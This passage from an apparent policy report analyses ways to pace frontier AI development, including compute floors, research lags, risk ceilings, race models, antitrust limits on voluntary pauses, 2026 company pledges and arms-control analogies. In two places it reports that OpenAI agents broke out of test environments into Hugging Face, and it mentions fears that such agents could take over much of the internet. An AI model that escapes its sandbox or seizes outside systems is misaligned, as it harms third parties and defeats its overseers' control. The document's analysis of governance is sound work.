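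The staged release restricted only outside users, while OpenAI continued development. In the summer, OpenAI had restricted development directly by pausing some training for two weeks and holding back larger runs for longer. On 28 August, six days before Astra's launch, it restarted a large training run that it had been holding back.

Such a limit can still reduce harm. An early research campaign with the November model found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity, and Mozilla has since fixed many of them. Defenders gain from this kind of head start even if the race continues. But a release limit does not protect against accidents inside the company. Riley notes that in July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from OpenAI's own test environments.

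### Four rules that reach inside the company

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals for American companies also cover internal use. They consist of four rules, which the government would normally introduce in order, using either the second or the third but not both.

The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that a company uses only internally. The government could require companies to use their compute only to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle. This rule comes first because it is the simplest to set up. During the pause, companies could still stockpile training data and make existing models cheaper to run.

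The second rule sets minimum shares of compute for two uses, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. A company could get around the customer minimum by paying an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models and send the data back, so companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Publication protects the safety minimum, because a company that used this compute to make its models more capable would pay for the whole experiment and share the results with its competitors.

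The alternative to floors is a lag, under which companies could use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. The public would probably get new models before the company's own researchers could use them, which would give society more time to respond. The lag has a larger effect when AI improves faster, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object to the lag.

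The last rule is a risk ceiling, under which each company could create at most, for example, a 1% risk per month of human extinction or permanent loss of control. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk. The AI Futures Project considers this the best rule if governments can run it well, because it slows companies only when slowing makes them safer. However, companies would pressure the assessors to rate them safe, and a hostile government could use the assessors' subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked.

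The first rule is the strictest, and later rules let some training resume. Only the safety floor gets stricter, rising from about 5% to 25% as auditors learn which publication rules work. The next table is based on a constant customer floor of 70%.

| Stage | Outside customers | Published safety research | Most that remains for developing stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 100% | 0% | 0% |
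| Floors at first | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| Floors later | 70% | 25% | 5% |

A low safety floor is therefore a cautious step for the auditors, but it limits development only loosely because it leaves five times as much compute for stronger models as the final floor does. The government could avoid this by setting a higher customer floor at first.

Any of these stages would greatly change how companies operate. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites one leading lab's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If spending reflects chip use, a 70% floor on the customers' share would require the lab to raise that share to at least 2.6 times its present level and find buyers for the extra capacity.

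The opening pause would be harder to arrange between countries. The AI Futures Project thinks that without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its chips for a time, because neither could quickly confirm that the other was using its chips only to serve customers.

### A share of a growing stock

An allocation floor limits a share of a company's compute, so it loosens as the company adds chips. If the company's compute doubles every six months, 5% of its compute in 20 months will equal about half of what it has today. A cap set in FLOP does not loosen this way, though better training methods weaken both kinds of limit.

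Floors also permit very large training runs. Suppose a company has a million H100 chips and may use 5% of them to develop stronger models. If it used all 50,000 for one run, it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, 100 times the cap in the MIRI draft, in about 24 days.

Companies could abandon floors quickly, because the chips that serve customers can also train models. A company that raised its research share from 5% to 50% would immediately have ten times the research compute, which would speed up its research about 3.2-fold under Gan's square-root rule. Customers would probably notice if a company took back that many chips, so rivals would have a warning that they would not get from a secret training site.

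### What an inspector would have to observe

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) sets out what a regulator would need to observe to enforce each of the four rules. The table adds release limits and training caps for comparison.

| Rule | What the inspector must observe | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Release limit | Who has access to the model | Internal use continues |
| Cap on training runs | The size of each run | Hidden chips and divided runs |
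| Pause with all compute serving customers | That no compute trains or improves models | Customers who produce training data |
| Allocation floors | How the company classifies its compute, and what safety research it publishes | Research disguised as customer service |
| Lag on research models | Which model the researchers use | AI research disguised as other work |
| Risk ceiling | The danger itself, as outside assessors judge it | Pressure on the assessors |

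The customer floor may be the easiest of the internal rules to check. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if penalties were harsh, though it would prefer auditors who work inside the company. It expects most research to mix safety with capabilities, so auditors would have trouble telling them apart. This matters less if the company publishes the research, because auditors would mainly have to confirm that it had done so.

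A risk ceiling is the hardest limit to use between rivals that rely on retaliation, because no instrument measures the risk of catastrophe. Two governments could sincerely disagree about whether a company had exceeded a 1% risk, and each might regard the other's response as the first breach.

The delay under a ceiling is also unpredictable, because a ceiling fixes the level of danger and the delay then depends on how well safety research works. Floors, pauses and lags instead fix when AI reaches each level of capability, so the danger depends on the research. In Gan's scenario, a ceiling delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as he assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A rival that needs a year to catch up would overtake the leader in the last two cases unless the leader abandoned the ceiling.

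### When a foreign rival keeps racing

*Agreements Have a Clock* compares these rules when one country adopts them and its rival keeps racing. The table gives the modelled chance of a global catastrophe. The first column of results applies if the danger ends when one country completes the 18-month stretch described earlier, and the second applies if it lasts until both have.

| Rule in the leading country | Danger ends with the first to finish | Danger lasts until both finish |
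|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Lag on research models | 87% | 97% |
| 12-month pause, compute to customers | 71%, and the lead is lost | 96% |
| Safety share raised to 25%, research unchanged | 57% | 99% |
| Research cut to 2.5%, usual 5% for safety | 57% | 83% |
| Floors with 5% research and 25% safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause, compute to safety research | 29% | 94% |

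These numbers come from a scenario and are not estimates of real risk. They rely on the AI Futures Project's judgement that an unrestrained American effort would carry a 75% risk on its own, and they assume that a rival follows a fixed path whatever the leader does. The ranking also depends on when the danger ends. In the second column, the ceiling and the lag are no longer worse than having no rule, and the pause with safety research loses most of its advantage.

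The settings also differ from the AI Futures Project's examples. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, where Gan describes the rules in more detail, the lag is 21 months instead of nine, and the ceiling is about 1.6% per company per month. Gan chose these values so that each rule would use up a year of the lead, so the results are a poor guide to the effect of a nine-month lag.

Without a foreign rival, the ceiling would reduce the danger from 75% to 65%, and the lag would reduce it to 68%. When the rival races, both increase the danger because they slow the leader mainly near the end. At full speed, AI covers the first half of the capability range in about 15 months and the second half in three. The modelled danger reaches the ceiling only in month 13, when each month is already far more dangerous than the early ones. Running the current model for a month without improving it carries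 a risk of about 0.2% at the start and about 45% at the end.

A late slowdown therefore gives the rival time to catch up while both countries are running their most dangerous systems. The rival's AI accounts for 13 percentage points of the risk with no rule, 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the lag. Floors instead delay development from the start, when waiting is much less dangerous and safety research can still protect every later model.

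Floors also come with five times the usual share of safety research, which accounts for some of their advantage. But timing matters even without the extra research. A steady cut in capability research to 2.5% of compute, with safety research at its usual 5%, lowers the modelled risk from 80% to 57%.

### What this implies for limits that tighten late

A stepwise limit with loose early steps could have the same problem as the ceiling. If one country adopted it alone, the early steps would hardly slow development, and the strict ones would take effect after AI had already become dangerous and the rival had had time to catch up. Under these assumptions, a country acting alone does better to put most of the delay at the start.

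An early limit can still be too strict. If the leader keeps 25% of its compute for safety but cuts capability research to 0.85%, the smallest share that preserves its lead, the modelled risk is 67%, compared with 41% at a research share of 5%. The leader's own AI accounts for only about 4 of those 67 percentage points, but the rival has much longer to cause a disaster. A near-total stop that lasts for years is therefore riskier in this model than a moderate limit, unless the rival stops too.

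The AI Futures Project prefers a risk ceiling to floors partly because it wants most of the extra time to come late in the process, when more capable AI could help with safety research. Gan tests a version of this argument for a single country with no foreign rival. If the productivity of safety research triples as AI advances, and half of what researchers learn early no longer applies to the final models, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves from the first day to month 9. Pausing then lowers the risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for pausing at once. If only one of those conditions holds, waiting brings almost no benefit.

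The case for late delay is stronger when both countries follow the schedule, because neither can catch up while the other slows down. A country that doubts its rival will keep to the later steps has more reason to prefer an early delay.

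## Whether competing companies would hold to a common pace

Companies in the same country can also overtake a rival that slows down, but their government can set one pace for all of them. It can fine a company that goes faster, order it to stop and send in auditors, as the four rules from the AI Futures Project would require. Without such a law, companies may find it harder to agree on a common pace than two states would, because there are more of them and competition law may forbid the agreement.

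### Why each company goes faster than all of them would choose

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three companies going through the stretch described earlier, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Each company picks the share of its compute that goes into developing stronger models and keeps to that share throughout. A catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three. If none occurs, each keeps a business of equal value, and one also wins commercial leadership, which is worth three times as much as such a business. A company that finishes a year before two rivals that are level with each other wins leadership 55% of the time instead of 33%.

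Each company therefore gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Gan asks how much danger a month's delay must remove before a company accepts it, and measures danger as the monthly risks added up over the whole period. If one rule slows all three companies together, nobody loses ground, and a month's delay is worthwhile once it removes 0.25% of risk. That figure is the monthly discount rate, the loss from receiving everything a month later. A company that decides alone wants the delay to remove

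Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%.

N is the number of companies, r is the discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start raises the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term is three times the discount rate because each company counts only a third of the danger from its own research. The second term, which makes up most of the total, is the incentive to win the prize.

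| | Compute for stronger models | Length of the stretch | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They race, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that delays arrival by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule without that restriction | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

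If speed no longer affected which company won, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement from a common rule. But if each company already counted all the danger from its own research, the same change would account for only 39% of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order of the two changes matters because a company that counts only a third of the danger gives every advantage of speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger.

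The contest matters less when the danger is lower. If full-speed development carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, the average would fall to 44%. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half their compute into research, then chose the pull of the prize to fit that assumption, so the prize's large role partly follows from it. No value would fit if the full-speed stretch took less than about 13 months. The numbers illustrate how the incentives combine and don't estimate how real companies would behave.

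Competition gets worse with more companies if the total danger stays the same for a given share of compute put into research. In the model, two companies would put 11% of their compute into research and run a 53% risk, while four or five would put in the maximum allowed, 95%, and run an 81% risk.

One company can do little alone to reduce the chance of catastrophe. If it cut its research to 0.06% of compute, its two rivals would reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same cut would achieve if it applied to all three companies. A milder cut to 10% by one company would achieve 30% of the effect of the same cut by all three.

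### A strict limit is more tempting to break

Gan's payoff formula also shows how the temptation to cheat changes as a common limit tightens. Suppose two companies comply and the third goes back to putting 50% of its compute into research.

| Common limit on research | Risk if all comply | What the cheat gains over complying | Risk with one cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of compute | 52% | 5% | 61% |
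| 5% | 40% | 10% | 55% |
| 0.06% | 6% | 41% | 40% |

Under the strictest limit, a company that cheats finishes 51 months before the others and wins the prize 96% of the time. Under the 10% limit, it finishes only ten months ahead and wins about half the time. A modest limit is therefore much easier to keep, but it leaves most of the danger. Tightening the limit in steps would only delay the stronger incentive to cheat.

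A government could make up the difference with fines. If it were certain to catch a company that cheated but could not take away its lead, the fine would have to be about 5% of the value of the company's business, not counting the prize, under the 10% limit, and about two-thirds under the strictest limit. With an even chance of detection, both fines would have to double, and the larger would exceed the value of the business. Courts might hesitate to impose a fine that large, so for a near-total stop the power to halt a training run early matters more.

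### When a rival can see and respond

In Gan's model, companies choose their pace once and never react to each other, so they cannot retaliate. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms and a rising safety threshold, and each firm can change speed at any moment. A firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up. The leader may go some way past the threshold, but then it stops until safety research or its rival catches up. Once both firms are at the threshold, they advance only as fast as safety does.

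Provided the danger is not so great that racing stops being a credible threat, two competing firms can permanently hold to a slower common pace without a contract if and only if each would earn more if both slowed down than if both raced. This is easier to sustain when the firms are more patient. But a firm that slows down alone still loses if its rival races regardless. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm slightly in the lead earns about 1.5% less by slowing until its rival draws level than by racing from the start.

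The threat also depends on each firm seeing what the other has built, because a firm that races in secret gains a lead that its rival's later response cannot erase. Suppose a new model stays hidden for L years, and the danger above the safety threshold is constant at λ a year. Pacing then holds if

(e^(kL) − 1)/k + e^(kL)/(r − α + β + λ) ≤ 1/[r − g(α − β)], where k = α − βg − r − λ.

The first term is what a firm earns by cheating while its rival still keeps to the pace, the second is what it earns in the open race that follows, and the right side is what it would earn by keeping to the pace permanently. α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, g is the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed, and r is the discount rate. The next table uses invented values of α = 0.5, β = 0.45, g = 0.5 and r = 0.1 a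 year.

| Danger above the safety threshold | Longest time a model can stay hidden before pacing fails |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% a year | Pacing never holds |
| 3% | 3.5 months |
| 5% | 16 months |
| 10% | 46 months |
| 25% or more | No limit |

Companies that think the danger is small can hold to a common pace only if they see each other's work almost immediately. Companies that think the danger is very large can do so without seeing each other's work at all, because breaking away would put their own profits at too much risk. In every row of the table, it is still also an equilibrium for both companies to race. These companies care about disaster only because it ends their profits, so owners who also cared about other people's losses would find a common pace easier to sustain.

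Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, consider firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, a firm can safely stop first, because it knows its rival will then prefer to stop too. Both stop, at the latest, when further progress would raise profits by a smaller percentage than the chance of disaster it brings. If firms learn of a stop slowly enough, racing forever, which makes disaster certain, also becomes an equilibrium.

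Each firm would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. If the firms are only moderately confident that their rival is rational, detecting a stop slightly faster can make both wait for the other, because waiting has become less risky. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is fast enough. If the firms trust each other very little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Weak transparency rules may therefore do little for a government that wants companies to slow down voluntarily, and could even make a voluntary stop less likely.

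### Why a voluntary pause may be illegal

Companies that cannot rely on watching each other could sign an agreement, but in the United States that may break the law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of such an agreement against the harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. A joint pause resembles an agreement to limit output because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

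The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models.

| How the pause comes about | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low | There is no agreement |
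| Each company signs with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Intermediate | One company's failed test stops another's work |
| The companies sign an agreement with each other | High | A court may treat it as an illegal limit on output |
| A statute requires the pause | Low | The companies are obeying the law |

Commitments, duties to notify rivals, verification and consequences for cheating would help a pause last. They would also help an antitrust plaintiff prove that the companies had made an agreement and what its terms were. A stepwise limit would probably be no safer in court than an immediate stop, since both restrict output and a stepwise schedule has more terms.

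Safety might not be an adequate defence in an antitrust suit. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue even if the federal government does not.

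The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors, which could clarify when a pause is lawful. Felstead thinks a law requiring developers to stop at defined capability levels would be the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Pacing like that in Fudenberg and Koh's models might avoid the antitrust problem, since each company would only be responding to what it saw. But rivals would still have to reveal their internal progress, and requiring them to do so would bring back some of the legal risk.

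### What the companies did in 2026

The companies' conduct is a rough test of the models. Most of their promises to slow down depended on what rivals did, and the measures they took alone either were temporary or did not limit their pace.

| When | What happened | Conditional on rivals? | Did it slow development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic favoured a joint pause | Yes | No |
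| June | Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause | Yes, and verifiably | No |
| Summer | OpenAI paused some training | No | Yes, for weeks |
| September | Anthropic promised access for outside evaluators | No | No |
| September | OpenAI promised the same | It followed Anthropic | No |
| September | Six companies signed a White House accord | They signed together | No |

The January statements came at the World Economic Forum, where, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve. Both described a coordination problem in which each company would stop if the others did. Neither offered to pause first, which is what the model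 predicts when companies can wait for confirmation.

Anthropic's June statement had the same structure but added a verification condition. According to Felstead, the company wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if systems existed to verify compliance and other developers at or near the frontier did the same. The statement restricts nothing until somebody builds those systems, but it is more specific than a general appeal. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all companies in an open letter to pause large training runs for six months. The letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no company paused.

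OpenAI's summer pauses, described in the previous section, are the clearest case of a company slowing itself down. They followed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI paused without waiting for a rival to do the same, and it resumed training without any common limit in place. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that a brief slowdown can benefit a company even if its rival keeps racing, provided the danger is high enough. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI was repairing its own security after a serious failure. A pause of a few weeks cannot show whether OpenAI would accept a lasting loss of its position.

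### The September call for pacing

The Hugging Face incident also influenced Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave it as one of two reasons for slowing down, along with AI's growing ability to build its own successors. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. The essay proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.
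2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step on its own. The second step would limit the speed of development, and Amodei wrote that some forms of it were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Because laws take time, he wanted companies to start setting standards together voluntarily, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. His call was a response to an incident, but the slowdown still depended on other companies.

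OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that pacing was needed and said his company would also adopt embedded evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would limit releases without pacing development.

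Altman's reply shows that one company's restraint can spread without an agreement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices attracted them, and he says this makes those companies more interested in adopting the practices. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead also speeds up the field. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this approach encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety.

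Rivals are probably more willing to copy a company's use of evaluators than its slowdown, because using evaluators does not take away a company's lead. In Gan's model, rivals barely slow down when one company does. Evaluators could also make a later slowdown easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh argue that evaluators can shorten the time internal progress stays hidden. Rivals need the evaluators' findings to respond, so reporting only to management or a regulator would not be enough.

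### An accord on safety that leaves speed free

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, set up an internal team to check that these controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not address how fast companies develop AI.

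Gan concludes that audits will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up. Audits could reduce the danger by getting companies to do more safety research, but in Gan's model the companies respond by racing harder. If all three companies in the model raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their compute, they would use the rest to develop stronger models and leave none for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, or to 4% if a common rule also set their pace. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel roughly a quarter to a third of the benefit.

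The model does not measure how well the audits would work, and they might catch failures like the one at Hugging Face. The accord does not require companies to publish the audit results, so rivals may learn little from it about each other's progress. Gan notes that even the regular meetings could raise concerns under competition law.

By November, Amodei had moved towards legislation, proposing a law with five elements, including speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He also wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and taken its first voluntary steps towards the rest of the framework.

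A law would bind every American company at once and largely remove the legal risk of slowing down together, but the government has so far resisted the idea. According to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the slowdown in September on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The accord leaves open whether its safety controls should become law, and even if they did, each company would still set its own speed.

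## Whether announced steps are carried out

A government that passed stepwise limits on AI might drop the strictest ones before they took effect. There is almost no record of how this plays out for AI, but states have limited chemicals and weapons for decades, sometimes in steps and sometimes all at once.

### A schedule that sped up

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. The original text, which Britain printed as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), capped each country's consumption at its 1986 level from July 1989, at 80% of that level from July 1993 and at 50% from July 1998. The parties later tightened this schedule, and the revised text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), lowers the cap to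 25% from 1994 and to zero from 1996, except for uses the parties agree are essential. Richer countries therefore had to stop two and a half years before the original schedule would have required them to halve their consumption.

The voting rules favoured tightening. The 50% cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for two-thirds of the consumption, voted to stop it. If the parties could not reach consensus on deeper cuts, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the consumption could adopt them, and they would also bind the countries that had voted against them. In the MIRI draft for AI, by contrast, either the United States or China can block a permanent tightening.

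Under the Montreal Protocol, countries report their own production and trade of ozone-depleting substances every year, and exporters and importers need licences, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*. The treaty has no standing inspectorate, but any well-equipped laboratory can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Other scientists later traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell again.

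Countries that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol faced the harshest penalties. UNEP's *Article 4*, the current text of the trade rules, required members to ban CFC imports from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. A non-member was exempt from both bans if it showed that it met the same limits. Members that fell behind usually got help first. Developing countries with low consumption could take each step ten years late, and according to the encyclopedia entry *Montreal Protocol*, a fund run jointly by rich and poor countries supported their phase-out. When Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline, the other parties offered aid and restricted its exports, and Russia ended production in 2000.

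Countries have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances banned under the Montreal Protocol, according to a 2022 assessment that Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) cites. The largest remaining problem comes from the treaty's exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. Negotiators exempted this use because they expected it to decline and to release only about 0.5% of the amount produced. Instead it grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% escapes. At current rates, this could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years. An AI limit that exempted a growing use of compute, such as serving customers, could leave a similar gap.

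### Nuclear ceilings and their end date

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, set three successive ceilings on long-range nuclear forces. It entered into force in December 1994.

| Years after entry into force | Deployed missiles and bombers | Warheads under the treaty's counting rules |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,100 | 9,150 |
| 5 | 1,900 | 7,950 |
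| 7 | 1,600 | 6,000 |

Under the START I nuclear arms treaty, inspectors visited bases, and each side used satellites to count silos and submarines. The treaty contained no fines or sanctions. A party that suspected a breach could raise it in a joint commission or withdraw. Russia and three other former Soviet republics took over the Soviet obligations. The United States and Russia both reached the final ceilings on schedule, by December 2001.

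Its successor, New START, entered into force in February 2011. According to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026), it allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* cites it as a model for phased AI limits because the parties had seven years to comply. But New START had no intermediate ceilings, only one set of limits with long notice, which both sides met in February 2018.

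Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, though the treaty's limits remained in force. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the ceilings until the treaty expired, and the United States made a similar promise, according to a Russian foreign ministry statement reported by BusinessDay. An American assessment quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* found that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead ceiling in parts of 2024, but the estimate is uncertain without inspections.

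The treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties used in 2021, so for five years both knew exactly when it would end. There is no public sign that either abandoned it early, although by backward induction both should have. This may be because a few hundred extra warheads would have gained them little.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the United States never formally answered a Russian offer to keep the treaty's ceilings informally for another year. President Trump wanted a better treaty, and American officials wanted limits that also covered China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons. China refused to join negotiations. RFE/RL reported that Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026". The ceilings thus lapsed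 mainly because the rivalry was no longer limited to the treaty's two parties.

Since then, the United States and Russia have come closer to the conditions of the restraint game. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said in February that Russia would respect the old ceilings only as long as the United States did. Russia could therefore exceed them in retaliation if the United States did so first, and the two countries have no agreed inspections. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster if the United States began to expand its arsenal.

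Talks on a replacement have made little visible progress. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had declined to discuss extending the limits. In October, the Kremlin was still calling for urgent talks, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. After the November summit in Shenzhen, Blinova (2026) wrote for Russian state media, in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, that Trump, Xi and Putin had agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but agreeing on that need sets no limits. Ten months is also too short a time to show whether informal restraint will last, especially since launchers are much easier to count by satellite than the warheads on them.

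### Two bans, one with inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, prohibited the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons at once and gave members nine months to destroy their stocks. It created no inspection body. A member that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, many of them at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. By the time President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence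 in 1992, the breach had lasted about 17 years. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before negotiations finished, so it had much less to give up under the ban than a country that still wanted them.

When the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, it also immediately banned making and using the weapons, but it let owners destroy existing stocks in steps. They had to destroy 1% within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and everything within ten, with a possible extension to 2012. This resembles the arrangement described earlier, in which the parties switch off all the chips on the first day and then destroy them gradually. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to watch the destruction and check chemical plants.

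Russia and the United States, which held the largest chemical weapons stockpiles, both missed the final deadline for destroying them. Russia was about three years late in destroying even the first 1%, and it finished in 2017. The United States finished in 2023, 11 years after the extended deadline. By then, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared. Much of the delay came from the expense of building safe destruction plants and from local opposition to them. Neither country used the other's lateness as a reason to stop.

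Lockwood and Thomas's theory of irreversible restraint would not have predicted that the chemical weapons schedule would succeed. In their basic model, steps get smaller over time, and a schedule fails if everyone knows which step is last. The chemical weapons steps grew (1%, 19%, 25% and 55%), and everyone knew which was last. The schedule probably succeeded because neither country still valued the weapons much, given its nuclear and conventional forces. If countries gain little enough by keeping the weapons, even a schedule with growing steps and a known last step can work.

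The inspectors did less well with undeclared weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up a declared stock of about 1,300 tonnes. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a weak penalty for a government fighting for survival. The treaty also lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any suspicious site in another member state, but no member had done so by the time the last declared stocks were destroyed.

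### When high compliance means little

States may comply with a treaty simply because it requires almost nothing of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, make this argument against a group of scholars they call the managerial school. These scholars had observed that states mostly keep their treaties although hardly anyone punishes breaches, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues reply that governments choose which treaties to sign and avoid those they expect to see broken. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less, plays easier music and still makes few mistakes.

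They measure the depth of a treaty by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their worked example, two countries begin with tariffs of 100% and have a discount factor of 0.95. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. If these countries tried to lower tariffs by five percentage points a year, the first seven levels would be sustainable on their own but the eighth would not. As in the earlier models, the parties would keep the early steps and break the later ones.

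On this measure, several celebrated limits look shallow. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Most CFC reductions came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, and two economic studies that Downs and colleagues cite found that the protocol added little to what countries were already willing to do. START I was deeper, cutting delivery vehicles by about 30% and warheads by about 40%. But the Soviet political system collapsed soon after the signing, so comparing the cuts with the earlier arms build-up may exaggerate how much the treaty achieved.

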